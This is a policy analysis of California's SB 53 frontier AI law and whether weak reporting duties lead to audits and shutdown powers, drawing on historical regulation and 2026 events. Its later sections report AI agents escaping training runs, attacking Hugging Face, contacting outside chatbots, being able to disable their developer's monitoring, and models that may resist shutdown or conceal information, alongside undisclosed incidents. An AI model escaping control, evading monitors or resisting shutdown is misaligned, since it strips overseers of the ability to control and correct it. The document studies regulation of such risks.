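SB 53 blocks stricter local regulation of frontier AI but places no similar limit on the state. Its duties add to those in other laws, and it preserves existing legal rights and remedies. A developer that complied with SB 53 could therefore still be sued under ordinary California law if its model injured someone. The legislature can also add new duties by a normal vote.

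### Climate policies passed in sequence

The best evidence for the supporters' reply comes from governments that adopted many mild climate policies before they put a price on carbon. In *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017) argued that early policies in California and the European Union reduced the cost of clean technology and built up industries that wanted further action, so each step made the next one easier and gave it more supporters.

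Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, looked for the same pattern across the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. They sorted climate policies into eight types, including subsidies, regulations, information measures and carbon prices, and recorded when each country first used each type in each of six policy areas, most of them sectors such as transport and buildings. In 12 of the 15 countries that had adopted a national carbon price by 2020, the carbon price tended to come after all seven other types. The average gap between the other policies and the carbon price ranged from about 5 years in the EU countries to 18 in Canada.

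Countries that adopted a price in a given year had already used about 11 more of the 48 possible combinations of policy type and area than countries that did not. If mild measures usually exhausted a country's willingness to act, the countries that adopted a price would probably have used fewer.

This doesn't prove that the mild policies caused the carbon prices. The difference shrank when the researchers allowed for national characteristics such as income and fossil fuel reserves, so some countries may be more willing to adopt climate policies of every kind. A government that already plans a carbon price may also subsidise clean energy first to soften the effect. Five of the 15 countries adopted their price together through the EU's trading system, so the sample contains only 11 separate decisions. The order of policies in countries that reached a carbon price also doesn't show how many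 other countries adopted mild policies and went no further. By 2020 the countries without a price had used an average of 24 combinations, so adopting many mild policies didn't guarantee a carbon price.

The experiments and the climate histories are compatible, because a mild policy may reduce support for a stronger one in the short run and still make it more likely to pass a decade later, once costs have fallen and new industries have grown. For AI, a delay of several years could be a serious problem even if the stronger law eventually passed.

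SB 53 also seems unlikely to build the kind of support that helped climate policy. Subsidies for solar power created companies that profited from stricter climate rules. A duty to publish a framework mostly creates work inside AI developers, where staff may prefer to keep the rules they built their reporting system around. Known compliance costs help supporters of stricter rules only if those costs are low, and the cost of writing reports is little guide to the cost of making a model safer.

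Audits resemble the climate policies more closely, because they create outside firms with a commercial interest in more oversight. Illinois required audits in its first frontier AI law. Similarly, in the climate data, countries that adopted carbon pricing more recently tended to have fewer earlier policies in place when they did so, after allowing for national differences, possibly because they could learn from the countries that went first. California's weak law may therefore do more to speed up stronger laws in other states than in California.

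## What separated the powers that grew, and how long they took

Britain's railway inspectors gained their first strong power within two years, American coal miners waited decades for broad federal safety standards, and several reporting powers never grew. The foothold argument depends on such powers growing (its fourth premise) and growing in time (its sixth), so it matters what the faster cases had in common.

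The table counts years from the first law. A zero means that the first law already included the power.

| First law and power | What prompted growth | Organised supporters | Organised opponents | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840: reports and inspection | Armagh, for existing lines | Inspectors; a railway workers' union | Companies with many MPs | 0 | 2 for new lines; 49 for old | 2, for new lines |
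| Massachusetts railways, 1869: investigation and advice | Replacement by a new commission | State legislature | Railway companies | 0 | 44 | 44, in part |
| US corporations, 1903: compulsory evidence | A court ruling and an election | Progressives; some businesses | Businesses that wanted only advice | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| US coal mines, 1910: research | Explosions | Miners' union | Operators; state governments | 31 | 42 (narrow); 59 (broad) | 42 |
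| Chemical releases, 1986: published totals | The first national totals | Environmental groups | Manufacturers | Other laws | 4, under another law | Other laws |
| US pathogens, 1996: control of transfers | Anthrax letters | Justice Department | No comparable lobby | 0; 6 for possession | 0; 6 for possession | 0; 6 for possession |
| California data breaches, 2002: notices to customers | Unclear for the first security duty | Consumer groups | Businesses that wanted one federal rule | No new power | 2 | No new power |
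| Dietary supplements, 2006: injury reports | Food poisoning, for the recall power | One trade group; some senators | Other companies | 0 | Some already in place | Some already in place; wider recall power after 4 |
| Greenhouse gases, 2009: yearly reports | No growth in the program itself | Companies and states that use the data | Parts of the oil industry | Other laws | Other laws | Other laws |
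| Federal Insurance Office, 2010: data from insurers | No growth | Consumer groups | Insurers; agents; state regulators | 0 | None after 16 | None after 16 |
| Company owners, 2021: ownership reports | No growth | Anti-corruption groups | Business groups | None | None | None |
| AI training runs, 2023: reports to the Commerce Department | No growth | Few | Republican Party | None | None | None |

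### Disasters and the people ready for them

The obvious explanation for why some powers grew is that disasters produce strong laws. Political scientists call a sudden, visible disaster that puts a problem on the political agenda a focusing event. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed which issues dominated discussion in their field. They could also lead interest groups to mobilise, often to try to expand the issue or contain it.

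Disasters explain the timing of the coal laws and the British brake law well. But the Federal Trade Commission gained its powers without a disaster, and some serious events led to little new law. The Centralia mine explosion led only to another reporting duty, and the Equifax breach did not lead to a federal breach law.

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare on Birkland's book *After Disaster* suggest one reason for the difference. His model of political attention includes the number of groups that join the debate, as well as deaths, damage and media coverage, and it fits earthquakes better than hurricanes. When witnesses in Congress discussed earthquakes in general, they talked mostly about the national program for reducing earthquake damage. Witnesses on hurricanes talked mostly about disaster relief, whether or not they were discussing a particular storm. Earthquake policy had scientists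 and engineers with a program to defend and improve between disasters.

The railway inspectors were in a similar position when the Armagh trains collided, since the Board of Trade had published its conditions for brakes twelve years earlier. The best argument for a reporting law without strong powers is probably that it may produce people who know what to ask for when legislators finally pay attention.

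The attack on Hugging Face was sudden and visible, but it killed nobody, so it may be a weak focusing event. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* notes that the effects of such events also vary by time and field. A steady series of small AI incidents might even make people less attentive. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* raises a related worry about COVID-19, which came with a flood of information, misinformation and political polarisation.

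### An agency's reputation

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter puts more weight on the agency. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), he argued that American agencies won freedom to act when many different groups came to value their expertise, which made it politically risky to refuse them. Of the three federal departments he compared between 1862 and 1928, the Post Office and Agriculture built this kind of reputation, while Interior mostly failed to.

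The history of the FDA, the subject of his later book *Reputation and Power* (2010), shows how reputation and disaster can together expand an agency's powers. The federal drug law of 1906 mainly covered contamination and false labels. From 1933 the FDA campaigned for a stronger law, partly with an exhibit of dangerous products that it could not remove from sale. In 1937 a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The FDA could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not. In 1938, 32 years after the first law, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

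Reputation explains the timing in the table less well. The railway inspectors and the Bureau of Mines both had respected experts for decades before they got strong powers. Expertise seems to affect who receives a new power and how precisely the law describes it. The Massachusetts railroad board also fits the theory poorly, because Charles Francis Adams used his excellent reputation in place of legal authority. An agency that persuades companies to cooperate may weaken the case for giving it more power.

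Cal OES, which receives California's incident reports, has had little chance to build a reputation in AI. If legislators learn nothing from its first yearly summary that they had not already read in the newspapers, Carpenter's theory gives little reason to expect them to trust the agency with more power.

### Who uses the information

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) asks why some American reforms last after the politicians who passed them have moved on. He argues, roughly, that a reform lasts if it changes who has something to lose. Airline deregulation survived because Congress closed the board that had set fares and the airlines rebuilt their businesses around competition. The tax reform of 1986 had few organised defenders, and Congress gradually restored special treatment for particular groups.

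This fits the powers that came under attack. The greenhouse gas program had companies to defend it, while the register of company owners had hardly any users yet. But a group can depend on data without wanting the agency that collects it to grow. State insurance regulators, for example, benefited from the federal effort to study home insurance but still preferred a weak federal office.

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, come closest to asking what makes a reporting law improve. They studied fifteen American and three international systems of public disclosure. They counted a system as improved if it covered more of the problem, its information became more accurate, and more people used it. They found that systems were more likely to weaken, because the costs fall on a few companies with strong reason to lobby, while the benefits are spread thinly over the public. The systems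 that improved had organised users, benefited at least some of the companies that had to disclose, and produced information people could understand.

American banks, for example, have to publish information about their mortgage lending, and community groups used it to expose discrimination and negotiate with lenders. Reporters in Atlanta used it in 1988 to document how banks avoided Black neighbourhoods, and the Boston Federal Reserve followed with a study in 1992. Some urban banks became good at serving the neglected borrowers and occasionally publicly supported the disclosure rules.

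The 1959 law on union finances had neither kind of supporter. Until 2000, a member who wanted to see a union's accounts had to visit a government reading room or pay for copies, which often ran to more than a hundred pages. Few members asked for anything better, and the system hardly changed for four decades.

Fung and colleagues measured the growth of disclosure, so their findings apply more to levels 1 to 3 than to the power to stop an activity. Still, they predict fitful progress, with advances after each crisis, where users are organised but companies gain nothing. This pattern fits coal mining rather well. They predict stagnation where neither side has a reason to press for improvement.

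Some developers support SB 53, but its confidential incident reports have no organised users. On this theory, letting researchers and competing developers learn from the reports would do more for the law's future than requiring companies to file another document.

None of the four explanations fits every row, but for California, organised users look like the factor legislators can most easily change before a disaster.

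### What a dozen cases can show

These cases are well known because people found them interesting enough to study, so reporting laws that achieved nothing are surely underrepresented. When a new law followed a disaster, as with the anthrax letters, it is hard to tell how much the earlier reporting power contributed to the law.

How long the powers took to grow also depends heavily on what counts as growth. In six cases, officials eventually gained binding standards closely connected to the original law. The first standard, however narrow, took 0, 2, 2, 11, 42 and 44 years, with a median of 6.5. A broad standard took 2, 6, 11, 44, 49 and 59 years, with a median of 27.5. A supporter of SB 53 could therefore cite 6.5 years and a critic 27.5 from the same six cases. Both medians are too optimistic as forecasts because they leave out the powers that never grew.

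The oldest cases may also be poor guides. Until the late 1930s, the Supreme Court's view of federal power made a national mining law harder to defend, and no similar limit prevents California from regulating companies in the state. But the recent cases do not clearly show powers growing faster. The pathogen controls expanded after six years, while the Federal Insurance Office has gained no authority over insurers in sixteen years.

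### The time available

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Binding safety standards would arrive in the spring of 2032 if they took another 6.5 years, and in 2053 if they took 27.5. For comparison, less than four years passed between the release of ChatGPT and the attack on Hugging Face.

The people who build these systems are worried about the next few years, not the 2050s. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called even a 10% risk that AI causes human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". If the danger is concentrated in the years before 2030, even the shorter interval is too long, whether the risk is 10% or far lower.

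Illinois adopted compulsory audits, a level 3 power, within about a year of SB 53, which is faster than most of the historical cases. The sixth premise therefore looks fairly safe for powers to check information, but much less safe for the power to stop a dangerous model. Regulators have often gained that kind of power soon after many people died. Waiting for deaths is a bad way to acquire it, and would not help against an accident that killed everyone.

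### Developers' growing weight

Waiting may also make strong powers harder to win, because the companies are becoming much richer. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives Anthropic's revenue up to June 2026, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) adds the third quarter. OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, and the best figures for it come from an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* and from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

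| Company and period | Revenue | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $41 million | Annual account, normally audited |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | Annual account, normally audited |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual account, normally audited |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | Part-year figure, normally unaudited |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Part-year figure, normally unaudited |
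| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | Unaudited; unnamed source |
| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | About $50 billion a year | Unaudited sales pace, not a year's actual revenue |

The two companies have counted revenue differently, so the table is a poor guide to which is larger, but the trend is clear enough. Anthropic's revenue was more than 110 times as high in 2025 as in 2023, and the company then took in nearly four times its 2025 revenue in a single quarter. Growth can slow, though, and OpenAI's annualized revenue did not rise in October and November.

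Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Its spending commitments may matter more to regulators. The Tech Portal puts them at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within a year. If a state ordered Anthropic to withdraw its best model, the company would lose sales while still owing most of that money. So even a developer that sincerely supports audits has a growing reason to fight a power to stop releases, and so do its shareholders and suppliers.

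A stock market listing brings some extra disclosure. According to Saini and Wang, Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that its models could try to "resist shutdown" or conceal information. The federal securities regulator can act against a materially misleading prospectus, but it does so to protect investors, who may lose nothing from a risk that falls mainly on other people.

The companies and their investors are also spending more on politics. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, opposed each other over AI in 2026. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that donors including OpenAI's president had given $125 million to Leading the Future, which wants light regulation. Public First Action, which favours stronger oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.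 *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic stipulated that its donations to a Public First nonprofit could not be used for elections.

The money achieved less than its amount might suggest. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the AI groups spent $79 million across 68 congressional races and that most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost. The same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In the costliest race, a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

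The industry may, however, have more influence through lobbying than through elections. Lobbyists may help write details that most voters will never read, such as the clause that decides whether an auditor can copy a company's files. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that the three companies' federal lobbying rose 61% in a year and that each set a record in the third quarter. Anthropic reported $2.11 million for the quarter, about 0.012% of its revenue, so it could spend far more if it thought the money would help. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts Meta's spending at $5.9 million.

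POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links the rise in lobbying spending to bipartisan criticism and the prospect of more regulation. The industry's size seems to attract opponents as well as lobbyists. The British railways are a sensible comparison, because even with so many directors in Parliament they could only delay the brake law. The AI industry's growing wealth will probably not stop California from adding audits or better incident reports. It is more likely to delay level 5 powers, which threaten the industry's revenue.

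### Ways to shorten the wait

Legislators can write a weak law so that it is easier to strengthen later. For example, they can let officials update definitions by rule, so that covering a new kind of model or incident does not require a new bill. The EPA used such a power when it doubled the list of chemicals in its Toxics Release Inventory.

A power to update is useful only if officials use it. In 1934 Congress authorized the Securities and Exchange Commission to set uniform accounting standards, but Fung and colleagues found that companies kept broad discretion over their financial reporting for the next forty years. The Labor Department did not overhaul the union reports created in 1959 until 2003. Non-union businesses supported that overhaul, while some longtime advocates of union transparency opposed it. Officials can also use a broad rulemaking power to narrow a law, as the Treasury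 did with the ownership register. A safer clause for SB 53 would let Cal OES add models and incidents but let only the legislature remove them.

Fees protect an agency's budget from competing demands on tax money. New York's charge on large developers has a precedent in drug regulation. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies and hire more reviewers, and decisions on new drugs became much faster. But the fees expire every five years, so the agency has to negotiate its goals with the industry before each renewal. For the first decade, the FDA also could not use the fees to monitor drugs already on sale. A permanent fee that covers investigations as well as paperwork would avoid both problems.

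Required reviews need few resources, and SB 53 already includes a yearly review of its definitions. Their value depends on what happens if officials ignore the result. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has required the EPA to review its main air-quality standards every five years. The agency has often missed the deadline, but citizens can sue. The American Lung Association sued over particle pollution, and in 1997 the EPA set its first limits on fine particles. California's legislature, by contrast, can ignore the SB 53 review.

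The most promising provision would state in advance both the stronger duty and the event that triggers it. In 1984 Congress told the EPA to write treatment standards for hazardous wastes and banned from landfills any listed waste that still had no standard after May 1990. Waste companies that might otherwise have welcomed delay had a reason to want the standards finished, and the agency issued the last major set on the day of the deadline.

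Banking law ties duties more directly to danger. Under a 1991 act, regulators must restrict a bank as its capital falls and normally close it, or take other drastic action, soon after its capital nearly runs out. The weakness of this approach is that capital figures can lag behind the danger. In the 2008 financial crisis, many banks were in deep trouble before their figures showed it. An AI law triggered only by fifty deaths would also act too late. A better trigger would be an event that can precede serious harm, such as a model's autonomous attack on an outside company. The law could then require an immediate independent investigation, followed by compulsory audits of every large developer.

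Such a clause could discourage reporting, since a developer that disclosed the first attack would bring audits on itself and its competitors. The state could reduce this problem by accepting evidence from victims and outside researchers, who exposed several of the 2026 incidents. It could also punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

A duty that takes effect only after such an attack might be easier to pass than one that applies immediately, because a company that considers the attack very unlikely should expect the duty to cost it little. But companies may not reason that way, since opponents had the audits removed from SB 53 even though they would not have begun until 2030.

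## Whether California's reporting law is growing

California has moved toward stronger powers over AI faster than most of the older cases would suggest. Within about four months of the attack on Hugging Face, the state had passed two laws on AI auditors, sued OpenAI, and published a plan that included emergency shutdown orders. SB 53 came first and appears to be leading to stronger powers already, but the order of events doesn't show that it caused these steps, and several might have happened without it.

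Of the steps in the table, only the auditor laws have changed California's statutes.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Status | Level of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 August | OpenAI asks for a duty to monitor models in training | Proposal | 4, in a narrow form |
| 9 September | SB 813 and AB 1405 on AI auditors | Law | Groundwork for 3 |
| 18 September | Executive Order N-9-26 | In force, but directed at state agencies | None over companies |
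| Late September | Subpoena to OpenAI | Use of an existing power | 3 |
| 16 November | Attorney general's suit against OpenAI | Allegations; no ruling | 4 over one company, if a court orders changes |
| 18 November | Wider incident reporting, within 48 hours | Proposal | 2 |
| 18 November | Independent testing, with findings sent to the state | Proposal | 3 |
| 18 November | State safety standards | Proposal | 4 |
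| 18 November | Emergency shutdown orders; power to cap AI that builds its successors | Proposal | 5 |

### OpenAI's request

Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to SB 53. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development. These duties would go beyond disclosure by governing how a company runs part of its research.

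The request came five weeks after Hugging Face announced the attack, so the incident was very likely the immediate reason for it. But OpenAI already had good reason to help write California's rules, because they could become a model for federal ones. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* explains that during 2026 the company had begun to describe compatible state laws as a basis for a national standard, an approach it called reverse federalism.

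OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would qualify, but an agent that disabled its own developer's monitoring probably would not, because no outside organisation would be involved. The state noted in its later lawsuit that in October OpenAI had reported finding internal agents that could do this, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

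### The auditor laws

Newsom signed SB 813, on independent audits, and AB 1405, on a register of auditors, less than three weeks after OpenAI's request. CalMatters points out that neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. The laws help create a profession of auditors that a later law could require companies to hire. Illinois, by contrast, required audits first.

Both bills were under way before the attack. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analysed an early version of AB 1405 for a hearing in July 2025, before Newsom had signed SB 53. SB 813 passed the Senate on 27 January 2026 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 813*). SB 53 had then been in force for less than four weeks, so incident reports probably had little to do with that vote either.

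The attack may have made the last votes easier, but it is not clear that the bill needed a crisis to pass. The Senate had already approved it by 31 votes to 7 in January, and LegiScan's *CA SB813* records that the Assembly passed it by 67 to 6 on 30 August.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the bill as it stood just before the attack. A seven-member commission, five of them appointed by the governor, would have written two kinds of standard. Auditors would have used one to check whether a system obeyed state law and the other to check whether it went well beyond the legal minimum. Failing to meet a standard would not by itself have made a company liable. The committee thought the lack of compulsory audits mattered more and more because industry, federal policymakers and other states increasingly supported independent evaluation.

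As evidence of this change, the committee quoted a June essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wanted governments to "go beyond transparency" and regulate frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test the models, and governments could block or reverse the release of any that failed. These are level 5 powers, and a leading developer was asking for them a month before the attack.

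Others had proposed a stronger regulator even earlier. In January 2026, when SB 53 had only just taken effect, the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure to create an independent commission with authority to regulate frontier AI companies.

### The governor's order

Newsom's executive order of 18 September gave the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. They had to consider how to put outside evaluators into AI companies, verify the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and make developers build a shutdown capability. Newsom also asked how the state could extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", a broader category than OpenAI had suggested. The order also sped up work on the two auditor laws, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting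 even stronger* (California Governor's Office, 2026).

Newsom had vetoed some of the same ideas in 2024. CalMatters attributes his change of mind to public alarm over the attacks, and says the alarm grew when a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Several industry leaders had also just endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, which made stricter rules easier for Newsom to defend. Newsom, a likely presidential candidate in 2028, could also use the subject to contrast himself with Trump.

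### The suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta could investigate OpenAI under existing law, a power that SB 53 did not give Cal OES. Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* reports that Bonta announced an investigation in September, and the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records that he served a subpoena at the end of that month.

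Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the claims rest on public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law. The first claim is that OpenAI's way of testing dangerous models created a risk to the public, and the second is that the company used unfair or deceptive business practices, partly by promising more safety than it delivered. Press accounts of the suit don't mention a claim under SB 53, and most of the case seems to depend on older law. The Unfair Competition Law also covers unlawful practices, however, so the state could in principle use it to argue that a company broke SB 53.

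The state claims that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public by the time of the suit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both figures are right, the public did not know about at least 53 incidents, or about two-thirds of the total. Bonta also said that OpenAI had failed to provide details of dozens of incidents.

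No court has tested the figure of 80, and it does not mean 80 successful attacks. Some of the incidents may have been brief or harmless. In one that the state describes in more detail, an agent allegedly escaped during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

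OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. This complaint about fairness is reasonable, since Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems, but it doesn't address the allegation about the number of incidents. The company also says it has published detailed reports, including independent ones, and will keep sharing information with the attorney general.

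The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from conduct the state considers illegal. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count violations differently, for example by each misleading statement, but the bigger threat is probably the order to change practices, which would amount to a binding safety standard for one company.

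The suit gives some support to the fifth premise, that a weak law does not block stronger action, since SB 53 did not stop the state from using its general laws. It gives less support to the second and third, because officials learned the larger number by investigating, which they could have done without SB 53. OpenAI may have confidentially reported some of the incidents to Cal OES, but there is no public sign that it did.

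### What the state's experts recommended

On 18 November, Newsom released the response to his order, an 85-page report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with advice from Cal OES and four outside experts. Besides the changes to incident reports and whistleblower protection, it proposed that the state set binding standards for safety, security and transparency, which independent auditors would turn into tests. The California Governor's Office says the standards would apply to all AI companies, while UA.News describes a duty on major developers of advanced models. A bill would have to settle this large difference in scope.

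An official could order a developer to halt a model immediately on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of it. The developer could challenge the order in court and ask for a temporary injunction, but would have to obey in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the power would apply whether the developer refused to contain the model or was unable to. CalMatters reported that developers of large systems would also have to show in advance that they could shut their models down.

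The report also proposed a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. The state would hold the power in reserve until automated research created a material risk of catastrophe. This is weaker than the ban that Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the report for including, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A campaign site, AI Special Session's *Newsom*, quotes the report as saying "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately". The campaign wants a cap now because it expects the law to move too slowly once the danger is clear.

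The trigger will be difficult to define. Developers already use AI for much of their programming, so officials would have to decide when an AI system has gone from assisting developers to building its successor. The proposed disclosure of computing used for automated research would help, but a small amount of computing might still produce an important advance. None of these powers exists yet, and each needs legislation.

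### Since the recommendations

Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days. He expected the work to take five or six months longer if it waited for his successor, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026). He raised the possibility of a special session but had not called one by early December.

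The calendar makes a special session unlikely. The previous legislature's two-year session ended on 30 November, and all its pending bills died. The new legislature meets on 7 December for no more than about two hours and then breaks until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, therefore told KALW that he expected the new administration to take up the subject (*Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability*, 2026).

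On 1 December Newsom said he would issue a second executive order the following week. It would let agencies begin administrative work on laws he hoped would pass within a few months, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026). Such an order could save time if the bills pass, but it can't give officials the power to shut down a model.

Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, but did not name them. Wolffe mentions two senators with relevant proposals. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, wants state safety standards and compulsory evaluations. If he succeeds, companies will have to give work to the auditors his first law provides for. Josh Becker announced a bill to control the pace of AI development in October, before the recommendations came out.

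Becerra's position has become much firmer since the campaign. CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that he and his Republican opponent had both declined in September to commit to Newsom's proposals. After winning, he called the November report a starting point and promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, fuller incident reports and "real shutdown authority". That list covers levels 2 to 5 but omits the power to limit recursive self-improvement, which he may still support.

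He will have strong financial reasons to be careful. Investors put $366 billion of AI-related venture capital into California in 2026, about 90% of all American venture capital, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). About half was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but a suit against one company threatens the state's revenue less than a power to stop any frontier model would.

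The legislature will also be without Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 and won a seat in Congress in November. He has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.

### What SB 53 contributed

Parts of the November plan build on SB 53. The plan includes a proposal to cut the law's reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, and the order to consider independent verification of safety frameworks made sense only because developers already had to write them. The law had also given Cal OES a role in AI safety, so Newsom had an agency to consult about accidents. Without SB 53, the state would have had to create these arrangements in the autumn of 2026 while also deciding how strict to be.

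SB 53 may also have helped by failing publicly. A Cal OES official testified that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold, which gave legislators a particular definition to fix. OpenAI's request and Newsom's order both addressed that gap. This contribution is real but perhaps small, because a state with no frontier AI law would have had an even more obvious gap.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 policy report, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He told CalMatters that the company was encouraged by the discussion of independent evaluation in the new recommendations. Developers and officials now share some experts and vocabulary, which should make a bill easier to negotiate but could also make it easier for companies to shape.

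The stronger powers, however, owe more to SB 1047, which already included outside audits and a shutdown capability. Wiener told CalMatters he was glad that the framework he "laid out in 2024" was still guiding policy. If California adopts these powers in 2027, it will partly be returning to SB 1047, which the weaker SB 53 replaced.

SB 53 has so far shown little sign of producing the evidence that Ziosi and her colleagues hoped would inform later policy. The July attack and the state's count of incidents both came to light in other ways. Cal OES may have received confidential reports that influenced its advice, but reports filed under the law have contributed little to the public argument for stronger powers.

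New York's experience supports this view. Governor Hochul also raised the idea of a kill switch in September, before her state had received any compulsory reports. The federal government responded to the same incidents by accepting a voluntary accord instead. The president's opposition to strict rules probably mattered more to that decision than the lack of a federal reporting law.

The incidents therefore best explain why Newsom changed his mind in September, while SB 53 mostly explains some of the wording and the choice of agency. But the auditor bills, Amodei's essay and the proposed ballot measure all came before July, so support for stronger oversight was already growing as the models improved. Without the attack, California might still have reached compulsory audits, though probably later, but a shutdown power seems much less likely.

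The first yearly summary from Cal OES is not due until 2027. If Becerra and the legislature move as quickly as he has promised, they may be negotiating a shutdown power before they have read it.
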